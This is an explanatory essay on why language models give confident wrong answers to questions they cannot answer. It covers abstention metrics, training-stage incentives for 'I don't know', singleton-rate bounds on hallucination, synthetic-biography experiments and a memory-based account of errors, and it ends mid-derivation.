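# Why language models answer confidently when they know the form of an answer but not its content

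## What abstention is and how it is counted

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants write their replies one word at a time, choosing each word at random according to these probabilities. An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, usually "I don't know", because the model has not learned the answer or because no answer exists.

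Suppose a user asks such an assistant, "When was Maren Tolquist born?" The name is invented, and no text in the model's training data connects it with a date. But much of that text connects other names with dates, and from it the model has learned that this kind of question is answered with a day, a month and a year. An answer such as "14 March 1962" would have the right form, but its content would be a guess.

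The same thing happens with questions about real people. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model with about 600 billion parameters, for the first author's birthday and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each reply followed the requested format but ignored the condition.

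Wen, Yao and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits* (2025), a survey of the research on abstention, define it as "the refusal to answer a query" and allow for degrees. For a question x and a draft response y, they write r(x, y) for the strength of the abstention, from 0 (the system returns y) to 1 (it declines altogether). The value depends on three scores that also run from 0 to 1:

- a(x), how far the question has an answer at all;
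- c(x, y), how confident the model is in its response;
- h, how well the question and the response agree with human values.

If any score is 0, then r = 1, and if all of them are 1, then r = 0. Otherwise, the system's designer picks a rule, such as a weighted average or a threshold. The score h covers refusals of harmful requests, which are a separate subject. When a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, the relevant scores are a and c.

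### Where "I don't know" can enter training

Developers train an assistant in stages, and each stage offers a different way to make "I don't know" the right response.

Pretraining uses by far the most text of any training stage. The model processes web pages, books and other documents, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the words that came next. This lowers the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true continuation. If the text is an unfamiliar name followed by "was born on", and the model has no information about the person, it does about as well as it can by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 days, for a loss of ln 365, or roughly 5.9. Putting most of the probability on "I don't know" would give a much higher loss, because people who write "was born on" nearly always go on to give a date.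 When the model later generates text, it has to sample one continuation, and the date it samples looks just like one it has learned.

Pretraining text can contain abstentions. In the formal setting of Kalai and colleagues, each time question c appears in the training text, it is followed by its one correct answer with probability α_c and by "I don't know" with probability 1 − α_c. A model that closely matches this text also answers with probability of about α_c, and if it never saw a person's date in training, its answer can only be a random date. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the peer-reviewed successor to the preprint, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues conclude that error-free text with many abstentions would not remove most of these errors. Their proof covers models straight out of pretraining whose probabilities match the frequencies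 in the text, and they note that later training stages aim to correct the errors. Experiments on this question were lacking for a long time. In the 2024 preprint of their survey, Wen and colleagues found no study of abstention in pretraining, and they proposed varying the amount of abstention data in the corpus or adding a term to the loss that favours abstention when the model is uncertain.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the training on example questions, each paired with a target response. This turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers questions. To add an abstention label, the developer takes a question that the pretrained model gets wrong and makes the target "I don't know" instead of the correct answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with trivia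 questions. Which questions receive the label matters a good deal, because a model that doesn't know an answer tends to make a blind guess, giving the response that best fits, as a group, the training examples whose answers it didn't know.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a grader gives each one, including any abstention, a numerical score, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes that both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. One gave −3 for abstaining, and the other gave 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. If abstaining scores −3, guessing has a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero, even if it is only 1 in 365. If abstaining scores 0, guessing is better only when p is above 0.6. The algorithm can only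 reinforce responses that the model produces at least occasionally, so it cannot reinforce abstention in a model that never abstains.

### Unknown and unanswerable questions

DeepSeek-V3 failed on an unknown question, which has an answer that the model has not learned. The question about Maren Tolquist is unanswerable, meaning it has no determinable answer. Questions that leave out a necessary fact or rest on a false premise are also unanswerable. In the survey's terms, an unanswerable question has a low a(x) for any model, while an unknown question has a normal a(x) and should produce a low c(x, y).

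This distinction matters for training data. "I don't know" is a correct target for an unanswerable question for any model. For an unknown question, it is correct only for a model that lacks the answer. A larger model trained on more text may know the answer, and the same label would then teach it to withhold something it has learned. A model may also be able to recognize an unanswerable question from its wording, as with an arithmetic problem that is missing a quantity, but it can't tell from the wording of "When was Adam Kalai born?" whether it has learned the date.

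The line between questions that have no answer and questions whose answer a model doesn't know is not sharp. Kalai and colleagues count unlisted birthdays as unanswerable, although each such person has a birthday. They also argue that better search and larger models will not bring accuracy to 100 per cent, so models will still need to abstain on some questions even as they learn more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the research, makes the same point about accuracy and adds that a model can always abstain.

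A model may respond in much the same way to a name that occurs once in the corpus and a name that never occurs. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this with more than 60,000 invented terms and entities. It recombined pieces of real names into new ones, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike", and kept only those that an exact search of a 2.3-trillion-token corpus could not find. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention rates on the invented names correlated at 0.755 with those on rare real names and at 0.322 with those on common real names. This is decent evidence that invented names can stand in for obscure ones in a test. It is weaker evidence about birthdays, because the benchmark leaves out people and a name missing from one corpus may still belong to something.

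Jung and Gonen also varied the form of the question, which bears directly on the Maren Tolquist case. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, treated about 4 per cent of invented terms as real when asked outright whether they existed. When asked for a date connected with the term ("When was X first introduced?"), which presupposes that the term is real, it gave a substantive answer 55 per cent of the time. Some models show the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, accepted 14 per cent of the invented terms as real but answered under 1 per cent of the date questions.

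### Two senses of out-of-distribution

Out-of-distribution means unlike the training examples. For an assistant the term is ambiguous, because pretraining and fine-tuning use different examples and a question can be unlike either set. According to Kang and colleagues, models tend to answer with a plausible falsehood when a question needs content from outside the pretraining data, and with nonsense when the question is outside the fine-tuning data. To study missing content by itself, they tested their models on held-out questions from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, so that the kind of question was familiar and only the knowledge was missing.

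If a developer fine-tunes a model only on birthday questions, with "I don't know" as the correct answer for unknown people, there is a fair chance that the model will abstain when asked about a new obscure name. The kind of question is familiar even though the name is not. The same model may fail to abstain on a train problem that omits the distance, even if it has learned everything about trains and division. Its training included many word problems answered with a number and none where the right response was to decline.

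An unusual question can lead a model to give a fluent wrong answer as well as nonsense. Kalai and colleagues, who treat distribution shift as a cause of error separate from missing facts, give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model that has mostly seen comparisons where one side is heavier may name one, even though the two weigh the same. Wen and colleagues' survey reports contradictory findings on whether abstention taught on one kind of question carries over to another.

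### Four outcomes and two rates

A question calls for either an answer or abstention, and the model either answers or abstains, which gives four possible outcomes. The model can rightly answer, rightly abstain, give an unsupported answer (answering when it should have abstained), or make a false abstention (saying "I don't know" to a question it could have answered).

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions and has learned the answers to 800 of them. It abstains on 80 of those 800 and answers 50 of the other 200.

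| | Model answers | Model abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions | 720 | 80 (false abstentions) | 800 |
| Unknown questions | 50 (unsupported answers) | 150 | 200 |

The unsupported-answer rate is 50 out of 200, or 25 per cent. The false-abstention rate is 80 out of 800, or 10 per cent. Each rate has its own denominator, whereas other common measures mix known and unknown questions. For example, the share of abstentions that were justified, which Wen and colleagues call abstention precision, is 150 out of 230, or 65 per cent. If the same model behaved the same way on a test with 500 known and 500 unknown questions, its precision would rise to 88 per cent, while the two rates would stay at 25 and 10 per cent.

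The survey's own table has a fifth cell, for wrong answers to answerable questions. A model can have learned a fact and still get it wrong on a given attempt. Suppose 36 of the 720 answers above are wrong. Abstention recall is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained, and the survey's formula counts those 36 among them. Recall is then 150 out of 236, or 64 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if only the unknown questions are counted. Both methods are defensible, but a reader comparing recall across papers needs to check which one each paper used.

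Researchers also have to decide which questions count as known. For trivia questions, Kang and colleagues sampled 12 responses per question from the pretrained model and called a question unfamiliar when the number of wrong responses passed a threshold. A question that the model answers correctly in 4 of 12 attempts could count as known or unknown, depending on the threshold. Moving the threshold moves questions from one denominator to the other, which changes both rates even though the model is the same.

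Researchers also have to decide what counts as abstaining. Wen and colleagues count "There is no such person" because it rejects the question. A reply that disclaims all knowledge and then guesses is a partial abstention. Jung and Gonen had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, make a yes-or-no judgement on each reply, after checking its judgements against those of four human annotators on 120 examples. They also read 64 of the abstentions themselves, all of which a scorer would record as successes. In 23 of them, the model being tested declined the question but made factual claims about something related, and 11 of those 23 replies contained false or invented information.

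### Why one rate is not enough

Many tests of abstention consist only of questions that call for it. Such a test can measure the unsupported-answer rate and nothing else. Here is the model from the example beside three cruder ones, on the same 1,000 questions:

| Model | Abstains on the 200 unknown | Unsupported-answer rate | Abstains on the 800 known | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
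| The model above | 150 | 25% | 80 | 10% |
| Abstains at random, three times in four | 150 | 25% | 600 | 75% |
| Abstains on everything | 200 | 0% | 800 | 100% |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

On the unknown questions alone, the model that abstains at random ties with the one that has some judgement, and the model that abstains on everything beats both. Only the known questions separate them. A quick check is to subtract the abstention rate on known questions from the rate on unknown ones. The first model scores 75 − 10 = 65 points and the other three score zero, because their behaviour does not depend on what they have learned. (Plain accuracy, which gives no credit for abstaining, fails in the opposite direction and puts the model that answers everything on top.)

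Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless as a model of language.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a one-sided test of 100 questions stripped of supporting evidence. The model should abstain on all of them, so its "correct" score is its abstention rate. In a separate 50-item evaluation that included answerable questions, the instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain on 10 per cent of the answerable ones. The 100-question test could not detect such unnecessary abstentions because it had no answerable questions.

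On the full set of invented names in *PhantomBench*, Llama 3.1 8B gave a substantive answer 7.3 per cent of the time and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1 per cent, against 73.3 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 12B. A low rate could mean that a model distinguishes names it has not learned from those it has, or that it abstains often on any question. Jung and Gonen therefore ran the same kinds of question on common real terms and entities, each with at least 500 occurrences in the corpus. Many of the models abstained more on the invented names than on the real ones. But the models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama and Qwen, also tended to abstain more than others on real ones, and Jung and Gonen conclude that their low answer rates may come partly from a general readiness to abstain.

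## Pretraining on synthetic biographies and on facts seen once

It is hard to check what a commercial model's pretraining data included about a particular person, so it is hard to be sure that the answer to a question about that person was missing from it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this problem by inventing 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. They trained a small model only on biographies of these people, so they knew which facts were in the training data and how often each appeared. Every biography states all six attributes, and the training text contains no examples of "I don't know".

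The values came from fixed lists of 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 majors and 500 companies. For each birth date, the program picked the year (between 1900 and 2100), month and day independently, so it could produce dates such as 31 February. No attribute depends on another, so the model cannot infer a fact from the rest of the biography and must store it.

To distinguish a stored fact from a memorised sentence, Zucchet and colleagues prepared 25 sentence templates per attribute, and for each person they used 20 in training and kept 5 for testing. Every template puts the person's name and the kind of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". They could therefore measure recall by the probability the model gives to "Statistics" at that point, without first teaching the model a question-and-answer format.

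They compared the model's loss on these values with a no-knowledge baseline, the loss of an ideal model that has learned how often each value occurs in the population but nothing about any individual. For the 100 majors, the baseline is ln 100, or about 4.6. The average over the six attributes, calculated from the sizes of the lists, is about 6.8. A model at the baseline is guessing, and its loss can fall below the baseline only if it has learned something about particular people.

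### The plateau before any individual facts

The standard run trained a 44-million-parameter network for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or about 32 biographies per person. The model learned very early which values each attribute can take and how common they are, and its loss fell to the baseline. The loss then plateaued, although the model was still processing new biographies at every step. During the plateau, it would complete "holds a degree in" with some major from the list, whoever the sentence was about. It began to connect names with their own attributes only after the plateau.

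The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues take this as support for a statistical explanation, in which the model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the values belong to that person. They also found a mechanical cause in the network's attention, which carries information from earlier words to the word being predicted. Early in training, the model attended mostly to words such as "degree", which are enough to predict how common each major is overall. Its attention to the person's name grew during the plateau.

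To test whether this was delaying learning, they trained a new model from scratch with the attention patterns of a copy that had already trained for longer. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from step 500 or 1,000, it learned more slowly than with those of an untrained network. In this experiment, learning the form of the answers first therefore delayed learning their content. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in networks of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network without attention.

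### Confident errors about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people they had left out of training. During the plateau, an unfamiliar name made no difference to the model because its predictions did not yet depend on names. Shortly afterward, as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, its loss on the held-out people rose above the no-knowledge baseline.

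A model's loss can be higher than the baseline, and so worse than if it had spread its probability evenly, only if it puts too much probability on wrong values. For example, if there are 100 equally likely majors and a model gives 90 per cent to one, picked without any information, and spreads the rest over the other 99, its loss is about 6.8 on average, against 4.6 for an even spread. A sampled answer is still right one time in 100, but the model's probabilities now give the false impression that it has learned the answer.

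On average, the model gave its top choice a lower probability for people who weren't in the corpus than for people who were, and its probabilities were more spread out. So the network contained some information that could have helped it tell known people from unknown ones, at least across a whole population. Nothing in the training data connected that information with a different kind of reply, because every sentence about every person ended in a value. Zucchet and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, and they have not tested how the gap changes as the number of people grows and limited memory becomes a problem.

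### Uneven exposure and new people

In the runs above, each person was equally likely to appear, unlike in real text. Zucchet and colleagues therefore varied the frequencies, making the probability of the i-th person proportional to i^(−α), so that everyone is equally common at α = 0 and a few people dominate at α = 1. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. A model can apparently learn from a few frequent people how to look up an attribute by name, then use the same mechanism for everyone else. Above that range the benefit shrank, probably because the model overfitted to the most frequent people.

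Uneven exposure also has a drawback, because the model takes longest to learn about the people who appear least often. Training first on a subset of people and then on the whole population avoided much of this problem. With 128,000 people, this schedule gave 94.9 per cent accuracy across the whole population. A model trained only on 83,000 of them learned 97.7 per cent of their attributes, or 63 per cent of the full population's. Such changes affected how soon and how much the model learned, but Zucchet and colleagues report that it remained overconfident about people who were not in its training data.

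Teaching a model missing facts through fine-tuning, so that it doesn't need to abstain, can make it worse at recalling the facts it already knew. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the trained model on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. With longer training, the model did start to learn the new facts. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped it recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

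Fine-tuning seems to damage the stored facts themselves. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network with no attention, trained to map random keys to values, lost its old associations in much the same way. The loss was also rapid partly because the people were new. In a corpus of 8,000 frequently mentioned people and 120,000 rarely mentioned ones, the model had learned roughly half the facts about the rare group, and fine-tuning on that group raised its accuracy to nearly 70 per cent without the same rapid loss. When the people are entirely new, the model starts out giving confident wrong answers about them, which training must first undo, and this is part of the problem.

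These results come from small models trained on tidy sentences, and most of those after the main experiment come from a single training run per setting. They still show how training on a corpus with no false statements can produce confident errors.

### From generating text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically, without assuming anything about the network. They compare generating a reply with judging whether a given reply is valid. The error rate for generation, err, is the probability that a generated reply is false. In the judging test, half the items come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are false replies picked uniformly at random.

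Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a reply if it would generate that reply with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false replies, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" for "is it valid") and |V| is the number of valid replies, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the replies it accepts and the share of the training text those replies make up.

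The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misjudge a reply. Each false reply makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging test. If the judge accepts it, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the judging errors. A valid reply that the judge rejects has half the weight in the test that it has in the training text. When δ is small, the model gives all the rejected replies about as much total probability as the training text does. The model gives each rejected reply a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together hold at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability falls on false replies.

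A stranger's birthday is a good check on the inequality. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date when it is used to classify dates as true or false. It is right about the 364 false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. There are two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", and δ is zero, so the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

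The reduction also covers errors with other causes. A model may misjudge replies because there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, or because it represents the problem badly, as when it counts letters in text that it processes in larger chunks. In both cases, the misjudgements imply a minimum rate of generated errors.

### Facts that occur once

For birthdays and similar facts, Kalai and colleagues use a model of arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from a fixed list and independently of the others, so no answer helps to predict another. As before, α_c is the probability that the training text answers question c instead of abstaining. Abstention always counts as valid, even when the training text contains the answer, so the error rate does not include false abstentions.

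A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once. Abstentions do not count towards this number. If S is the set of singletons and N is the total number of training examples, the singleton rate is sr = |S|/N. The theorem is that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, any training method produces a model with

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E_c| is the number of false answers to question c, and the minimum is over all questions. For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample and shrinks as N grows. The last term is the miscalibration again.

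Kalai and colleagues also prove that the floor is nearly as low as it could be. An efficient algorithm exists that outputs a calibrated model, with δ = 0, and with the same 99 per cent probability has

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

Both inequalities are the same in the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues and in the *Nature* version. Theorem 2 became Theorem 3, with identical terms and constants, and the reduction was also renumbered. The larger revisions concern how tests score abstention, which is a separate argument.

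The proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in the journal's supplement, starts from an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. An example removed at random from a training set is absent from the rest exactly when it occurred once. The share of examples that occur once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new, which statisticians call the missing mass. An "I don't know" about a rarely mentioned person would look like a singleton, so Kalai and colleagues treat all abstentions as copies of one example, which adds at most one to the count. With 100 million examples, the singleton rate is within about 0.1 percentage points of the missing mass, again with 99 per cent probability.

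If a person's date never appeared in the training text, training cannot depend on it, so we can treat the date as chosen at random after training ends. By then, the set of dates the model accepts for that person is already fixed. The model misjudges half the test items about that person on average, whichever dates it accepts, because accepting more dates makes it more likely to accept the true one but also makes it accept more false ones, and the two effects cancel. Across all such people, twice the judging error is about equal to the missing mass, and the reduction turns this into a lower bound on generated errors.

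### A corpus where 20 per cent of the examples are singletons

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a corpus in which 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once. A pretrained model should then give false birthdays at least 20 per cent of the time. With the other terms put in and δ set to zero, the figures depend on the size of the corpus:

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for sampling | Lower bound on err | Upper bound for the calibrated algorithm |
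|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

So "at least 20 per cent" is a fair summary for a very large corpus but not for a small one.

The 20 per cent singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose a corpus has 100 million statements of a birthday. Twenty million people appear once each, and another 4 million appear 20 times each, making up the other 80 million statements. The singleton rate is 20 per cent, although 83 per cent of the people are singletons. If instead 20 per cent of the people appeared once and the rest 20 times each, the singleton rate would be only about 1.2 per cent, and the floor would nearly vanish.

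The algorithm behind the upper bound memorizes every birthday that appears in its training data, even once, so a model need not get the singletons wrong. The algorithm's errors are all about people whose birthdays never appeared there, and the singletons are used only to estimate how often questions about such people come up. A real network may also forget some of the birthdays it was trained on, which would add to its errors.

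### How seldom text marks ignorance

The calibrated algorithm guesses a date for an unseen person exactly as often as the text would give one, so its error rate depends on how often the text abstains. Suppose 40 per cent of birthday questions are about people with no date in the training text. If text of this kind always gives a date, the algorithm answers all those questions and gets nearly all of them wrong, for an error rate of about 40 per cent. The error rate falls to about 20 per cent if the text gives a date half the time, and to about 0.4 per cent if it gives one only 1 per cent of the time.

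This limits Kalai and colleagues' conclusion that adding abstentions to the corpus would not resolve most errors. That conclusion holds as long as the singleton rate stays high. Abstentions lower the rate because they add to N and never to S, so enough of them in the right places would bring the floor close to zero.

Ordinary text probably contains very few admissions of not knowing. Neither version of the paper counts them, so this is an inference from how people write. A person who doesn't know a date of birth usually leaves it out, so the dates that do appear come mostly from people who knew them. In the synthetic biographies used by Zucchet and colleagues, α_c is exactly 1 by design, and it is probably close to 1 in encyclopaedias and obituaries.

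A further difficulty with relying on human-written abstentions is that "I don't know" in a document reflects what its writer knew, while the model would need examples of what to do when its own training was insufficient. Someone writing an obituary for a local newspaper gets the date of birth from the family and states it as confidently as an encyclopaedia states Einstein's. The obscure person's birthday appears in one document and Einstein's in thousands, so the model is much less likely to have learned the obscure one. But both sentences are equally confident, and the model learns to continue them in the same way.

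### Calibration and the models that escape

The bound is informative only when δ is small. To argue that pretraining makes it small, Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor s, then rescaling so that all the probabilities still sum to 1. At s = 1, the rate at which the loss changes with s has magnitude δ. If δ were not zero, a slight change in s would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. This argument applies to any network flexible enough to make such an adjustment. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's measurements, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning. However, questions with four options are quite different from questions about birthdays, so a pretrained model could be well calibrated on one and not on the other.

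The theorem allows a model that abstains on everything and so never errs. If the training text contains no abstentions, such a model puts all its probability on replies that never occur in the text. Then δ = 1 and the bound is negative.

A more useful model would abstain only where it has to. Suppose the training text always gives a date, and a model has learned the right one for 80 per cent of questions and answers "I don't know" to the other 20 per cent. When the model is used to judge replies, it accepts all of its own, so the accepted replies have a total probability of 100 per cent under the model. The same replies make up only 80 per cent of the training text, because the text gives dates where the model abstains. The miscalibration is therefore 20 percentage points, just enough to cancel a singleton rate of 20 per cent. A model that abstains on exactly the questions it has not learned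 must therefore differ from its pretraining text by the same amount as the errors it avoids.

Later training can cause such a departure. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues respond to writers who call hallucination inevitable that this is true only of base models, which have had only pretraining. They give the example of a simple system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says that it doesn't know. The journal version includes a similar point, that models should not hallucinate after alignment and so should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

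### Tests and objections

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough to train by the thousand. Each fact was a film entry with six parts: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They trained a bigram model on 10,000 entries and used it to generate another 10,000. Because a bigram model picks each part based only on the one before it, it could easily join pieces of two true entries into a false one. Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent by changing how often each fact was repeated.

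The rate of false entries rose with the singleton rate in roughly a straight line, from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The theory predicts a rise, but the slope was only about a half. At a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the models produced false entries about 10 per cent of the time, which is less than a simple reading of the bound would allow. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate, but it does mean that the singleton rate is not a reliable forecast unless calibration is also measured. Miao and Kearns chose not to treat the bound as an equation because they found that the coefficients varied a lot with the type of model and data.

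They also deliberately miscalibrated language models by repeating some of the biographical examples used to fine-tune them. Repeating as little as 5 per cent of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent without loss of accuracy, and the reduction was significant in 6 of the 8 configurations they tried. This supports the idea that calibration and errors are linked, but the models were not abstaining. Repetition shifts probability towards facts that the model has learned well. A model can stay with those facts when it is free to choose what to write about, but not when a user asks for a particular fact, such as Maren Tolquist's birthday.

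In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues cite this study as largely corroborating the theory. The published study lists its reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which match the initials and affiliations of two of the article's authors. This is no reason to doubt the measurements, but a replication by a separate group would be stronger evidence than the citation.

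Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, object to the role of calibration. They work with an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2024), which covers only statements, not questions or abstentions. They replace calibration with a simpler property, innovation, which is the total probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. They assume that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Then a calibrated model facing a large missing mass must innovate, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, produce falsehoods. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't help if the model keeps making new claims.

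This corrects the theory's emphasis more than its conclusion. A model can be badly calibrated in many ways, most of which would not reduce its errors about birthdays. Zucchet and colleagues' overconfident models had lost their calibration on strangers but still got them wrong. The kind of miscalibration that helps is the kind where the model says "I don't know" instead of guessing. Das and Srivastava's framework has no separate category for such replies, so it cannot show how much of the problem they would solve.

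Das and Srivastava also point out that one version of the 2024 bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough. Kalai and Vempala had avoided this by adding an assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, and Das and Srivastava show how to avoid it without that assumption. The singleton bound with abstentions does not have this problem because its sampling term shrinks as the corpus grows.

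Kalai and colleagues discuss two other difficulties in their papers. First, they assume that the training examples are ideal dialogues, with questions drawn from the same distribution as users' later questions. They concede that this is unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when the assumption fails. Second, models often invent references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in many places and should have a low singleton rate. They answer that a low singleton rate removes only one reason for errors, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of publications.

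The synthetic biographies are an even clearer case of errors without singletons. With about 32 biographies per person, practically nobody in that corpus appears only once, and the singleton bound is zero. The model nevertheless made confident errors about people absent from its training data. The theorem does not cover these errors, because it averages over questions from the training distribution, and the 16,000 held-out people had no chance of appearing in it. In that sense their content was out-of-distribution, although the sentences were familiar in form. An invented name such as Maren Tolquist is in the same position as the names of the held-out people. On this evidence, even training on a corpus that repeated every real birthday many times would not teach a model to abstain when asked about her.

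## Small networks taught to tell facts from invented strings

Zucchet and colleagues used biographies that were all consistent with one another, so nothing in their training data marked a claim as false. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) trained small networks on many correctly labeled facts and non-facts. The facts came from a fixed list repeated throughout training, while new non-facts were supplied continually. Each network still gave some non-facts the same high scores as the facts.

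Guo and Li attribute these errors to limited memory. Missing data cannot explain them, because every fact was in the training set many times, so the singleton bound and the missing mass are both zero.

### Membership testing

Membership testing is the task of deciding whether an item is on a list. In Guo and Li's version, the universe contains u plausible claims, such as "Maren Tolquist was born on 14 March", and n of them are facts. Training stores some information about the list of facts in the network's weights. Given a claim, the network returns a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the claim is on the list. Guo and Li assume a closed world, where every claim not on the list counts as false. Accepting a non-fact corresponds to an unsupported answer, and rejecting a fact corresponds to a false abstention.

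A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom devised in 1970, can check whether an item is on a list without a neural network. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program calculates several positions from the item's text and sets the bits there to 1. To check an item, the program calculates its positions again and accepts it if all those bits are 1. Every item on the list passes. An item that isn't on the list also passes if other items happen to have set all of its bits. The filter doesn't record which item set which bit, so the program can't use it to distinguish a false match from a true one.

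Filters save space by accepting some unlisted items. A filter that accepts every listed item and a share ε of all others needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per listed item, however long the items are. A filter that accepts one unlisted item in eight therefore needs at least 3 bits per listed item. An exact list of 15,145 random 15-letter strings, like the one in Guo and Li's main experiment, would need about 58 bits per string.

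### The memory needed per fact

Guo and Li generalize this result from yes-or-no answers to scores. They measure the difference between the scores on facts and the scores on non-facts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum is over all possible scores x. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and infinite if P gives some probability to a score that never occurs under Q. If a filter accepts all facts and one non-fact in eight, P gives "accept" a probability of 1 and Q gives it 1/8, so the divergence is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

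Their theorem covers the case where the number of facts is large but they make up a vanishing share of the universe. The least memory that can keep the errors within chosen limits is then

n × KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits,

plus a term that becomes negligible per fact. Here μ_K is the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N the distribution on non-facts, and they are the pair with the smallest divergence among all pairs that meet the limits. Memory means the number of bits of information that the weights contain about which claims are facts. No method can manage with less, and some method gets arbitrarily close. If only one pair of distributions has the smallest divergence, any method that approaches the minimum memory must also approach that pair. The theorem therefore determines what kind of errors an efficient network makes as well as how much memory it needs.

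The 3 bits can be derived from a long numbered series of tables, each of which accepts a random eighth of all claims. A given table accepts all n facts with probability (1/8)ⁿ, so finding one that does takes a search through about 8ⁿ tables. Writing down that table's number takes log₂(8ⁿ) = 3n bits, or 3 per fact. The table also accepts an eighth of the non-facts, because the search tested only the facts. Guo and Li describe a filter that uses a similar search, with equations in place of tables. It reaches the minimum but is too slow for practical use.

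### The best scores under log-loss

Guo and Li apply the theorem to log-loss, the same kind of loss that developers use in pretraining. A score of x gives a loss of −ln x on a fact and −ln(1 − x) on a non-fact, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss. A network with little memory might therefore avoid such mistakes by giving doubtful claims middling scores.

The best solution uses only two scores, x* and 0. Every fact gets x*, as does a fraction q* of the non-facts, and all other non-facts get 0. The memory per fact is log₂(1/q*), so a network with 3 bits per fact has q* = 2⁻³, or 12.5 per cent. Each additional bit halves q*, so it falls to 1.6 per cent at 6 bits and 0.1 per cent at 10.

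If the network gave some claims intermediate scores to mark them as more doubtful, it would need memory to keep facts out of that group. It reduces its loss more by using that memory to reject non-facts outright. It then has no information to separate the remaining non-facts from the facts, so it gives them all the same score.

Guo and Li express x* through the average loss on facts. It can also be derived from the training weights, by a short calculation that is not in their paper. Suppose each fact counts w times as much as each non-fact. With q* fixed, the loss is proportional to

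−w ln x − q* ln(1 − x).

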